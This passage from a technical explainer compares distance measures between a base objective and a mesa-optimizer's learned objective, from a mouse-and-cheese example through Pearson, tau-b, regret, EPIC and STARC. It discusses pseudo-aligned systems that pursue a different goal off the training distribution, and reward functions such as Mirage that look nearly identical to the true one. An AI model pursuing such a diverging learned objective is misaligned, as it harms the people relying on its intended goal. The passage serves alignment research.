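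Dividing the change in f from switching outputs by ν(x) gives the difference between the two outputs' base utilities. If the mouse's tasks are equally likely, switching from the corner to the middle in Task 1 lowers f by 0.5. Dividing by the task's probability of 0.5 gives a difference of 1, as in the table.

This determines the differences between base utilities within a task, but not their overall level. We could add 3 to every base utility in Task 1 and subtract 3 from every base utility in Task 2, and f would stay the same for every system. Such shifts change no choices, so they don't matter as long as the distance ignores them.

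We can't calculate base utilities this way for tasks with a probability of zero, because we would have to divide by zero. Suppose that training used only Task 1. Then f depends only on where the mouse goes in Task 1, and the base utilities in Task 2 could be any four numbers. We chose the table's numbers, (0, 1, 0, 0.5), by deciding that cheese matters. We could equally have decided that reaching the corner matters and written (1, 0, 0, 0). Both choices fit f perfectly, but under the second, the corner-seeking mouse does exactly what it should.

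Tasks with a probability of zero are common. If the cheese could lie at any point on the floor, with no point singled out, each exact position would have a probability of zero, and f would constrain u* only over whole regions of the floor. If f is the average score on a finite list of training examples, every task not on the list has a probability of zero.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a related case, in which developers program the search themselves and train the system's objective directly to predict the base reward. They note that the learned objective is still underdetermined outside the training distribution. The algebra above shows that f is underdetermined there too, even before any system has learned anything.

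We can now restate the 2019 definitions. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if u_m is equivalent to u* on every task in X, under whatever notion of equivalence we adopt. It is pseudo-aligned if the two are equivalent on the training tasks but not on all the others. Both definitions apply only if someone has extended u* to the tasks that f does not cover. Anyone who refers to "the same base objective" under a new task distribution already assumes such an extension, since the new distribution may give weight to tasks that had none before.

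Robust alignment in this sense is possible. If a mouse's plans included all four places, and its g gave each plan a score equal to the amount of cheese the plan would obtain, its u_m would be identical to u* in both tasks. The construction allows training to produce such a mouse but does not guarantee it.

### The units of g

The induced mesa-utility has a freedom of its own. Multiply every score that the mouse's g gives in Task 2 by 1,000, and leave Task 1 alone. In Task 2, u_m becomes (1,000, 0, 0) on the corner, the middle and the door, and the mouse still goes to the corner. More generally, we can replace g_x with

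a(x) g_x + b(x)

for any positive number a(x) and any number b(x), chosen separately for each task. The system's outputs stay the same, because each search compares candidates for one task only.

If the search always finds the best candidate, any change to the scores that keeps the candidates in the same order leaves the outputs the same. For example, scores of 10, 9 and 0 could become 10, 1 and 0. The spacing between scores matters if the system sometimes picks worse candidates at random. A mouse that chooses with the probabilities above makes fewer mistakes when the differences in g are larger. The spacing also matters if the system is unsure what a plan will lead to and averages g over the possible results.

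We can't rescale the base utility separately for each task, because f adds up scores from different tasks. With equally likely tasks, a mouse that always goes to the corner and a mouse that always goes to the middle both have an f of 0.5. If we doubled the base utilities in Task 2 alone, the second mouse's f would rise to 1 and training would select it over the first.

A mesa-optimizer might have a similar exchange rate between tasks if it had to divide a resource such as time or energy among them. It would then have to weigh a gain on one task against a loss on another, so its g would need comparable units across the two. The construction doesn't provide such a rate because it runs a separate search for each task.

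Subtracting u_m from u* directly is therefore meaningless. In Task 1, the two rows of the table match on C, M and D only because g gives the corner 1 point. If g gave it 1,000, the mouse would behave the same way, but the rows would no longer match. A distance must either put the scores on each task on a common scale before subtracting them or use only their order.

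## Which distances suit two sets of scores for the same outputs?

Each comparison covers one task and leaves out any output that no plan leads to. For the mouse, this removes the tunnel and keeps the corner (C), the middle (M) and the door (D), so each objective becomes a list of three numbers.

| | C | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base utility u*, Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base utility u*, Task 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
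| Induced mesa-utility u_m, both tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any sensible distance is zero for Task 1, where the two lists are identical, and positive for Task 2, where the mouse misses the cheese. The candidate distances differ in how they change when g's scores change but the mouse's choices don't, and in what makes a disagreement large.

### Straight-line distance

For these lists, the straight-line distance, also called L2, is

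L2 = √( Σ (u*(o) − u_m(o))² )

where the sum runs over the outputs o. For the mouse, it is 0 in Task 1 and √2, about 1.41, in Task 2.

Multiplying every score that g gives by 10 doesn't change the mouse's behavior, but it raises the L2 distance in Task 1 from 0 to 9. That is more than six times the original distance in Task 2, even though the mouse gets the cheese in Task 1 and misses it in Task 2. Similarly, adding 5 to all of g's original scores raises the Task 1 distance from 0 to about 8.7. L2 distance can also make opposed objectives look close, which is the other failure that Skalse and colleagues describe. For example, two objectives that score the corner 0.01 and −0.01, and everything else 0, are only 0.02 apart.

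Rescaling both objectives to bring them as close as possible doesn't repair L2. Gleave and colleagues point out that we can shrink any two lists of scores towards zeros and make the distance as small as we like. They therefore tried rescaling only one objective and dividing the resulting distance by the other objective's distance from zero. On a single task with L2, this gives a number between 0 and 1, but the number is 1 whenever the two lists are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The corner-seeking mouse in Task 2 would be exactly as far from the base objective as a mouse that ran away from cheese.

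### Putting both lists on one scale

A better repair is to give both lists the same average and the same spread before comparing them. We subtract each list's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In Task 2 both lists have a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.47, so they become

- u*: (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71)
- u_m: (1.41, −0.71, −0.71)

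The squared differences are 4.5, 4.5 and 0, and their average is 3. The Pearson distance between the two lists is half the square root of this average, or 0.866. Halving keeps the distance between 0 and 1. Multiplying g by 10 or adding 5 to it does not change the distance, because normalization removes both changes.

The average product of two normalized lists is their correlation ρ, so the average squared difference is 2 − 2ρ. This gives the formula that Gleave and colleagues use to compare totals of reward:

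d = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In Task 2, ρ is −0.5, which again gives 0.866. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, interpret the same formula geometrically. After we subtract the means, each list is an arrow, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, and d is the sine of half that angle. In Task 2 the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so d is the sine of 60 degrees, which is 0.866.

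The square root is needed to satisfy the triangle inequality. Statisticians often use 1 − ρ without the root and also call it the Pearson distance, but *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (Solo, 2019) shows that this version breaks the inequality, often by a wide margin. In the mouse example, a third objective that scores the corner and the middle equally, with scores (1, 1, 0), has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the two objectives in Task 2. Without the root, the distance from u* to u_m is 1.5, but the route through the third objective is only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With the root and the halving, the direct distance is 0.866 and the route through the third objective is still 1, so the detour is now longer, as it should be. Using an easier stand-in for the base objective therefore requires the version with the root.

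Solo also discusses √(1 − ρ²), which obeys the triangle inequality but is zero when ρ is either 1 or −1. This suits a biologist who wants to group genes whose activity rises and falls together or in opposite directions. It is unsuitable for comparing objectives, because a system that maximizes cheese would be at distance zero from one that minimizes it.

The formula is undefined for an objective that gives every output the same score, because its standard deviation is zero. Skalse and colleagues handle the equivalent case by representing such an objective as a list of zeros. Half the root of the average squared difference is then 0.5 between this objective and any objective whose scores vary, and 0 between it and any other constant objective.

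### Which outputs count

The calculation above gave the three outputs equal weight. Choosing different weights can change ρ, and therefore the distance, even though the mouse's behaviour stays the same. If we ignore the door in Task 2, the two lists become exact opposites and the distance rises to 1. If we give the door 98% of the weight and the other places 1% each, the distance falls to 0.71, the value for two unrelated objectives.

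Gleave and colleagues show that a poor choice of weights can make a harmful reward function look almost identical to the true one. They built a reward function called Mirage for a task in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Rewards in this task accrue over many steps, but the weighting problem is the same. When they weighted situations by how often an expert visits them, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005. Weighting by a randomly moving agent's visits gave 0.017. A mixture of the two kinds of behaviour gave 0.397, because only the mixture reached the spot often enough to reveal the problem. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

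We can work out for a single task how the weights limit what the distance tells us about regret. Call the output that u* ranks highest a, and the output that the system chooses b. On the normalized scale, g scores b at least as high as a. Any loss by the standard of u* must therefore come from the gaps between the two normalized lists at a and b. The weighted average of all the squared gaps is 4d². If a and b each have a weight of at least p, their two squared gaps add up to at most 4d²/p, and it follows that

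regret ≤ 2 s d √(2/p)

where s is the standard deviation of the base utilities. For the mouse in Task 2, the right-hand side is 2.0 and the actual regret is 1. A small distance does guarantee a small loss, but only if p is not tiny. In the Mirage example, p was tiny under the expert's weights, because the expert almost never went near the spot that a system trained on Mirage would seek out.

The bound also contains s, so a small Pearson distance means that the loss is small compared with the spread of base utilities, and one terrible output can make that spread very wide. Suppose the door in Task 2 leads to a trap, which both objectives score at −10. The lists become (0, 1, −10) and (1, 0, −10). Because they agree about the trap, which matters most, their correlation rises to 0.986 and the Pearson distance drops from 0.866 to 0.082. The mouse still goes to the corner and misses all the cheese.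 The small distance is reasonable if the mouse might otherwise have gone through the door. If every remotely competent system avoids the trap, the small distance mostly reflects agreement about an output that no such system would choose.

### Counting reversals

The Pearson distance also depends on the spacing of g's scores. For example, the distance between scores of 10, 9 and 0 and scores of 10, 1 and 0 is 0.42, although both sets rank the outputs in the same order. If only the order of g's scores affects behaviour, we may prefer a distance that uses only the order.

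The classic distance between two rankings is the Kemeny-Snell-Bogart distance. Kemeny and Snell proposed it for strict rankings, and Bogart extended it to rankings that leave some options uncompared. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) gives a form that also covers ties. For each ranking, list every ordered pair (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. The distance is the number of pairs that are on only one of the two lists. A reversed pair of options adds 2, and a pair that only one ranking ties adds 1. In Task 2, the corner and the middle are reversed, which adds 2. Only the base objective ties the corner with the door, which adds 1, and only the mesa-objective ties the middle with the door, which adds another 1. The distance is therefore 4, out of a possible 6 for three outputs.

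Statisticians more often report a coefficient, Kendall's tau-b. Let P be the number of pairs of outputs that both objectives rank the same way and Q the number that they rank in opposite ways. Let X be the number of pairs tied only by one objective and Y the number tied only by the other. Then

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

τ_b runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. For the mouse, it is 1 in Task 1. In Task 2, P is 0 and Q, X and Y are all 1, so τ_b is −0.5.

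The coefficient can be turned into a distance with (1 − τ_b)/2. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs that the two objectives rank in opposite ways, and it works well. With ties, it can break the triangle inequality. The objective that scores the corner and the middle equally is again an example. Its τ_b with each of the other two objectives is 0.5, so the distance through it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, less than the direct distance of 0.75. As before, taking the square root fixes this. If we record each pair as +1, −1 or 0 according to which output an objective prefers, τ_b is the cosine of the angle between two such records. Van Dongen and Enright's result covers cosines as well as correlations, so √((1 − τ_b)/2) is a proper distance.

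### Tau-b in practice

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses tau-b, under the name Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to check reward functions against human judgment. A person ranks some trajectories (records of an agent's behaviour from start to finish), and the coefficient compares this ranking with the reward function's.

In their driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash therefore averages 4, which beats staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking of the four options agrees with most people's on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Including gambles in a ranking recovers some of the information about the spacing between scores that a ranking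 of guaranteed outcomes leaves out. If a crash scored −100 instead of −50, the three guaranteed outcomes would keep the same order, but the gamble would average −1 and rank below staying parked.

The coefficient seems to help people choose between reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to pick the better of two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the same performance measure later used to judge the agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a person's less consistent rankings.

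*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real human judgments and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see how their current weights scored each pair of clips that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Those six reported a 30% lower workload. Agents trained on their reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, but the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

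The same study turns the coefficient into a training target called Soft-TAC. Tau-b jumps whenever two trajectories change places, so gradient descent can't use it directly. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a pair that the reward model gets badly wrong has almost no influence on training, whereas it has a large influence under the usual loss. In time trials in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards lapped in 270.7 seconds on average, compared with 277.7 for the usual loss. In the landing task, the two methods did not differ significantly.

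In the grid world, the coefficient's value on 12 trajectories closely tracked its value on 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, found that predicting success takes more comparisons. They had a language model write reward functions for racing, and used a version of the coefficient without ties to discard the unpromising ones before the compute-intensive training. When they tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two reward functions would produce the preferred driver, it did comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. Their own runs had collected at most about 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

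These findings are compatible. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, the grid world is far simpler than a motor race, and estimating a coefficient is easier than predicting the result of training. Sampling error also explains part of the difficulty. If the preferences were independent, a coefficient based on 40 of them would have a standard error of up to 0.16, and one based on 100 up to 0.10. The coefficients of two decent reward functions can easily differ by less than that.

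### What each objective would choose

Counting reversals treats all pairs alike, so a disagreement about the two best outputs counts no more than a disagreement about the two worst. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, object that people mostly use preferences to choose things. Their example has five options, ranked from x₁ down to x₅. Swapping the top two or the bottom two gives a ranking at a Kemeny-Snell-Bogart distance of 2 from the original. But swapping x₄ and x₅ changes a person's choice only when those are the only two options available, while swapping x₁ and x₂ changes it whenever both are available, which is the case in eight sets of options.

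They propose the top-difference semimetric, where "semimetric" means what we have been calling a pseudometric. A menu S is any set of options that might be available. For each menu, take the set of best options under each ranking and count the options that belong to one set but not the other. Then add up the counts:

D = Σ_S | best(S, u*) △ best(S, u_m) |

The symbol △ stands for the options in exactly one of the two sets. In the five-option example, D is 16 for the person who swaps the top two options and 2 for the person who swaps the bottom two. In general, swapping two neighbours with k options ranked below them changes the choice from 2^k menus, and each of those menus adds 2 to D. D therefore doubles each time the swap moves up one place in the ranking.

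For the mouse in Task 2, there are four menus with more than one output.

| Menu | Best under u* | Best under g | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, M | M | C | 2 |
| C, D | C and D | C | 1 |
| M, D | M | M and D | 1 |
| C, M, D | M | C | 2 |

The total is 6, and the largest possible total for three outputs is 8. Nishimura and Ok calculate that the maximum rises to 26 for four outputs, 70 for five and 178 for six. Dividing by the maximum keeps tasks with the most outputs from dominating a comparison between tasks of different sizes. Adding up every menu becomes impractical as the number of outputs grows, but Nishimura and Ok provide a formula that avoids this.

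The Kemeny-Snell-Bogart distance and the top-difference treat ties very differently. Suppose we compare a strict ranking of four options with two others, one that swaps the second-best option with the worst and one that is indifferent between all four. The Kemeny-Snell-Bogart distance is 6 in both cases. The top-difference is 8 for the swap and 17 for indifference, because an indifferent system might choose anything from any menu. The larger distance for indifference seems right for our purposes, since a system whose objective doesn't distinguish between outputs gives us no reason to expect good ones.

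With complete rankings, the top-difference is zero only if the two orders are identical. In Gleave and colleagues' example, the user and the system both rank A first but disagree over B and C, so the top-difference is above zero (D = 2).

Whether this disagreement matters depends on how likely A is to be unavailable. The top-difference gives every menu the same weight, as if a fair coin toss decided whether each output is available. Dividing D by the number of menus, including the empty one, gives the average mismatch under that assumption, which is 6/8 or 0.75 for the mouse. If a room almost always offers all three places, we should give the full menu more weight. Nishimura and Ok's weighted version gives weights to options instead of menus. It would suit someone who cares more about mistakes involving the trap than about mistakes involving the corner, however the two objectives rank the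 places.

### Regret

The top-difference still doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. In the table above, the menu of corner and door adds 1 because u* scores them equally and g does not, but the mouse loses nothing by choosing the corner. The menu of middle and door also adds 1, but there the mouse might lose all the cheese, because g scores the two equally and u* does not.

Regret measures the cost directly. For one task, it is

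regret = max u*(o) − u*(m(x))

where m(x) is the output that the system gives. The mouse's regret is 0 in Task 1 and 1 in Task 2. It is in units of base utility, which here means pieces of cheese. We need no scale for g, because g enters the formula only through the output it selects. If several outputs tie for the best score under g, we have to decide whether to use the worst of them or their average. When only the middle and the door are available, the mouse's regret is 1 by the worst case and 0.5 by the average.

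Despite these advantages, regret is not a pseudometric. It isn't symmetric. If we swap the two objectives, we get the loss that g would assign to going for the cheese, in units that have no meaning outside the mouse. Regret also violates the triangle inequality, even if every objective's scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose three objectives score the outputs A, B and C as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
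| True objective | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stand-in | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| System's objective | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing by the stand-in gives B, which loses 0.1 by the true objective. Choosing by the system's objective gives C, which loses only 0.1 by the stand-in but loses everything by the true objective. So we can't check a system against an approximate version of the base objective and assume that small regrets add up to a small regret. We can make the equivalent inference with Pearson distances, which is one reason to accept the extra assumptions they require.

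Regret on the full menu also doesn't reflect disagreements below the top, such as the one over B and C in Gleave and colleagues' example. We could calculate regret for each menu and average the results. This would take other menus into account, as the top-difference does, and also measure how much value is lost. But it requires probabilities for the menus, which few people will have.

### Systems that choose at random

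All of these calculations assumed that the system picks its favourite output. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who tries to infer an agent's rewards while the agent is still learning, and they judge the observer's guesses by three standards. The weakest is best-response distance, which is regret added up over the guesses. The strongest is a norm, such as L2 or the largest single error, which requires the guess to match the full set of scores. Between them is a comparison of two Boltzmann policies, which choose outputs in the way that the error-prone mouse chose plans, with β in place of 1/τ:

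π(o) ∝ e^{β u(o)}

A larger β makes the choice less random. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π_m(o) ln( π_m(o) / π*(o) )

where π_m follows g and π* follows u*. In this direction, the divergence is large when the system often chooses outputs that a follower of u* would rarely choose. With β at 1, it is 0 for the mouse in Task 1 and 0.36 in Task 2. With β at 5, the Task 2 figure rises to 4.9, because two policies that rarely make mistakes overlap much less.

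Adding a constant to g doesn't change the divergence, but multiplying g by 10 raises the Task 1 figure from 0 to 0.55. This increase is correct, because a mouse that chooses in this way does behave differently when g is multiplied. Randomness gives g a unit it otherwise lacks, because we can express the difference between two scores as a ratio of choice frequencies. But the unit isn't cheese, so it doesn't justify subtracting g from u*.

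Stricter distances require more evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that observing an agent whose average regret falls to zero is enough to match its best action, but not to guarantee a small divergence or a small norm. An agent that always takes the same action might value only that action, or it might value all actions equally. If the agent instead settles into a Boltzmann policy with a known β, the observer can use its occasional worse choices to recover all its scores up to a constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also warn that matching the best action may be of little use in practice, because a reward function that is right only about the best action can lead to bad behaviour in a new environment.

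### The mouse by every measure

The table gives the results for the mouse, including the version of Task 2 in which the door leads to a trap that scores −10 under both objectives. The KL figures use β = 1, and the Pearson figures weight the outputs equally.

| Measure | Task 1 | Task 1, g × 10 | Task 2 | Task 2 with trap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 9 | 1.41 | 1.41 | The gap between the raw numbers |
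| KL divergence | 0 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.46 | How differently two noisy choosers behave |
| Pearson | 0 | 0 | 0.866 | 0.082 | Whether the scores rise and fall together across outputs |
| Kemeny-Snell-Bogart | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | How many pairs the objectives rank differently |
| Tau-b (1 means full agreement) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.33 | The balance of agreement and disagreement over pairs |
| Top-difference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | How much the best choices differ across menus |
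| Regret | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | How much base utility the system's choice loses |

Adding the trap reduces the Pearson distance by about nine tenths and the top-difference by a third, but leaves regret unchanged. A distance could therefore halve because the system now makes better choices, or only because the test included more outputs that any system would avoid.

The measures are easier to compare at zero, their value for perfect agreement. If the L2 distance is zero, so is the KL divergence. If the KL divergence is zero, the scores differ at most by a constant, so the Pearson distance is zero too. If the Pearson distance is zero and every output has some weight, the two objectives rank the outputs in the same order, so the Kemeny-Snell-Bogart distance and the top-difference are zero. If the order is the same, regret is also zero.

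None of these steps works in reverse. Adding 5 to g changes L2 but not the divergence, and multiplying g by 10 changes the divergence but not the Pearson distance. Replacing scores of 10, 9 and 0 with 10, 1 and 0 changes the Pearson distance but not the order. Swapping the two worst outputs changes the order but not the regret, as long as the best output remains available.

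## What changes when outputs unfold over many steps?

So far the mouse has chosen one place per task and collected its score immediately. Many systems act repeatedly, and each action affects what they can do next. If we treat each whole sequence of actions as one output, a mouse with two options at each of 20 steps has more than a million sequences to compare, so researchers usually compare the rewards for single steps instead. This creates a problem, because two objectives can reward every step differently and still favor exactly the same behavior.

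### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a starting state (which may be random), and a probability for each next state s′ given the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. The return is the total reward, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

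Let R₁ be the reward function behind the base objective, and assume for now that the mesa-objective is also a reward function, R₂. Each reward function ranks policies by their average return, which we write as J₁(π) or J₂(π) for a policy π.

### Different rewards, same preferences

Suppose the mouse moves between the corner (C) and the middle (M). The cheese is in the middle, so each step that ends there earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Now assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add this to the reward for every step:

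γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. With a potential of 10 for the corner and 0 for the middle, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to C | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C to M | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| M to M | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M to C | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The shaped reward seems to describe a mouse that likes being in the corner, since it gives +9 for going there and −9 for leaving. If we weight the four steps equally, the Pearson distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.

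But the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A mouse that starts in the corner, goes to the middle and stays there has an original return of 10 and a shaped return of 0. If it keeps alternating between the two places, the returns are 5.26 and −4.74. If it never leaves the corner, they are 0 and −10. Shaping subtracts 10 from every return. The potential of each state that the mouse passes through is added when it arrives and subtracted when it takes its next step, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

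Gleave and colleagues build on a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Any other addition to the rewards changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

The guarantee covers only comparisons from the same starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can reverse a ranking when the starting states differ. For example, starting in the corner and then staying in the middle has a higher original return than starting in the middle and alternating (10 versus 4.74), but a lower shaped return (0 versus 4.74). This matters if people judge clips of behaviour that begin in different states.

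Designers use shaping to give a system earlier feedback. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal version for a model that writes proofs, in which the potential depends on how promising the proof is so far. The shaping term is then negative at the first error, so the model gets feedback before the whole proof fails. The true prospects of a partial proof are unknown, so the paper uses the ideal version as a guide to good feedback and not as a guarantee.

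### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), dates from 2020. It first converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here s, a and s′ describe the step being scored, while S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula compares the step's reward with the average rewards for random steps from its start and end states. Raising the potential of s lowers the step's reward and the average for random steps from s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. Changes to the potential of s′ also cancel, and the last term removes any constant.

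In the mouse example, the shaped reward for the step from the corner to the middle is −9. If both places are drawn with equal probability, the shaped reward for random steps averages −5 from the corner, 5 from the middle and 0 overall. The standard form for this step is then −9 + 4.5 + 5 − 0 = 0.5. The original reward gives 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, which is also 0.5. The standard forms also match for the other three steps.

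EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms, which here is 0. Gleave and colleagues prove that if a system follows the best policy for R₂, its loss by the standard of R₁ is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ d / (1 − γ)

where d is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. K is large if the best policies often take steps that have little weight in the comparison.

Some of EPIC's random steps may be impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has never seen such steps, so its scores for them can be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replaced them with steps drawn from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses this standard form:

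C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Now S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term can still include an unrealistic step, because S″ need not be reachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their experiments learned rewards were not very sensitive to it. They give no bound on regret.

### Bounds in both directions

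Like shaping and rescaling, S′-redistribution leaves preferences unchanged. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a mouse on a slippery floor takes an action that is equally likely to land it in the corner or the middle. A reward of 1 in either place has the same average as a reward of 2 in the middle and 0 in the corner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

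The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023 remove all three differences. They first canonicalize each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all those that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ is a random next state given s and a, and V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once, and then return to the fixed policy, than to follow that policy from the start. The second step divides c(R) by its size, which removes differences of scale. The third measures the distance between the two results:

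d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

With straight-line (L2) distance, the ½ keeps d between 0 and 1. STARC is a family of distances because it also allows other measures of size and distance.

Skalse and colleagues set two requirements for a good distance. The first concerns any two policies π₁ and π₂ where R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. A distance is sound if, for some constant U,

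J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the regret from switching to the policy with the higher return under R₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, so a small distance guarantees that the switch loses only a small share of that gap. The bound covers partial improvements under R₂ as well as switches to the best policy for R₂.

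The second requirement is completeness. For some positive constant L, every pair of reward functions must have at least one pair of policies, again with R₂ ranking π₂ at least as high as π₁, for which

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

A large distance then means that some switch favored under R₂ would cause a large loss. Without soundness, a small distance can be falsely reassuring, and without completeness, a large distance can be a false alarm.

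Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete. We can see why by describing a policy as a list of how often it takes each step, with later steps counting for less. Its average return is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. This makes each reward function an arrow pointing towards policies with higher return, and a STARC metric tracks the angle between two arrows, ignoring directions in which no policies differ. If the angle is small, raising the return under one reward function can't lower it much under the other. If the angle is large, some policies have equal returns under R₂ but very different returns under R₁.

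They also prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics, d and d′, agree up to constant factors. For some positive numbers k and K′,

k · d′(R₁, R₂) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) ≤ K′ · d′(R₁, R₂)

for all pairs of reward functions. So in a fixed environment, there is essentially one distance with both guarantees. But the theorem doesn't say how large the factors are, and two distances that agree up to a factor of 1,000 may be very different in practice.

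### What EPIC misses, and what it keeps

EPIC isn't complete, because it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. More worryingly, it isn't sound either. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the mouse controls very little of them.

Suppose the floor is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to land in the corner or the middle whatever it does, and its only choice is whether to squeak. Both objectives give a reward of 20 for landing in the middle. R₁ adds 0.1 for squeaking, and R₂ subtracts 0.1. They rank policies in opposite orders, so a mouse that maximizes R₂ does as badly as possible under R₁. But the EPIC distance is only 0.005, because both objectives contain the same large reward for landing in the middle. The STARC formula averages over where the mouse lands, which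 leaves only the opposite rewards for squeaking, and gives a distance of 1.

EPIC's distance is more useful if the floor might dry. The mouse could then choose where to go, and the reward of 20 would matter far more than the squeaking. On a dry floor, the STARC distance is also 0.005. EPIC deliberately ignores the environment so that its distance still applies if the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. Robust alignment concerns changes in conditions, so we would want the STARC distance for each environment the system might face.

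### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they found the best policy under each reward function, calculated the share of possible return it would lose under the other, and averaged the two losses to get the regret. The table shows how closely some of the pseudometrics correlated with regret. Each column uses the same measure for both scaling and distance. L1 adds up the absolute differences.

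| Standard form | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC did best in both columns, but switching from L2 to L1 closed nearly half of EPIC's gap to the L2 version of STARC. Rescaling matters even more than the choice of norm, since without it the correlation for STARC's standard form with L2 falls to 0.146. Correlations for the true STARC metrics ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although all of these metrics agree up to constant factors. The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, came from a variant that removes shaping but not redistribution, so it isn't strictly a STARC metric.

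The experiment measured regret only for the best policies, so it tested less than the theorem guarantees. It may also have favoured STARC, because the researchers drew a separate random reward for every possible next state. That leaves a lot of redistribution to remove, more than many hand-written rewards would have.

A second test used Reacher, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. They compared the true reward with four alternatives and did not halve the distance, so it can range from 0 to 2.

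| Alternative reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with shaping added | 0.90 |
| True target plus a less important second one | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

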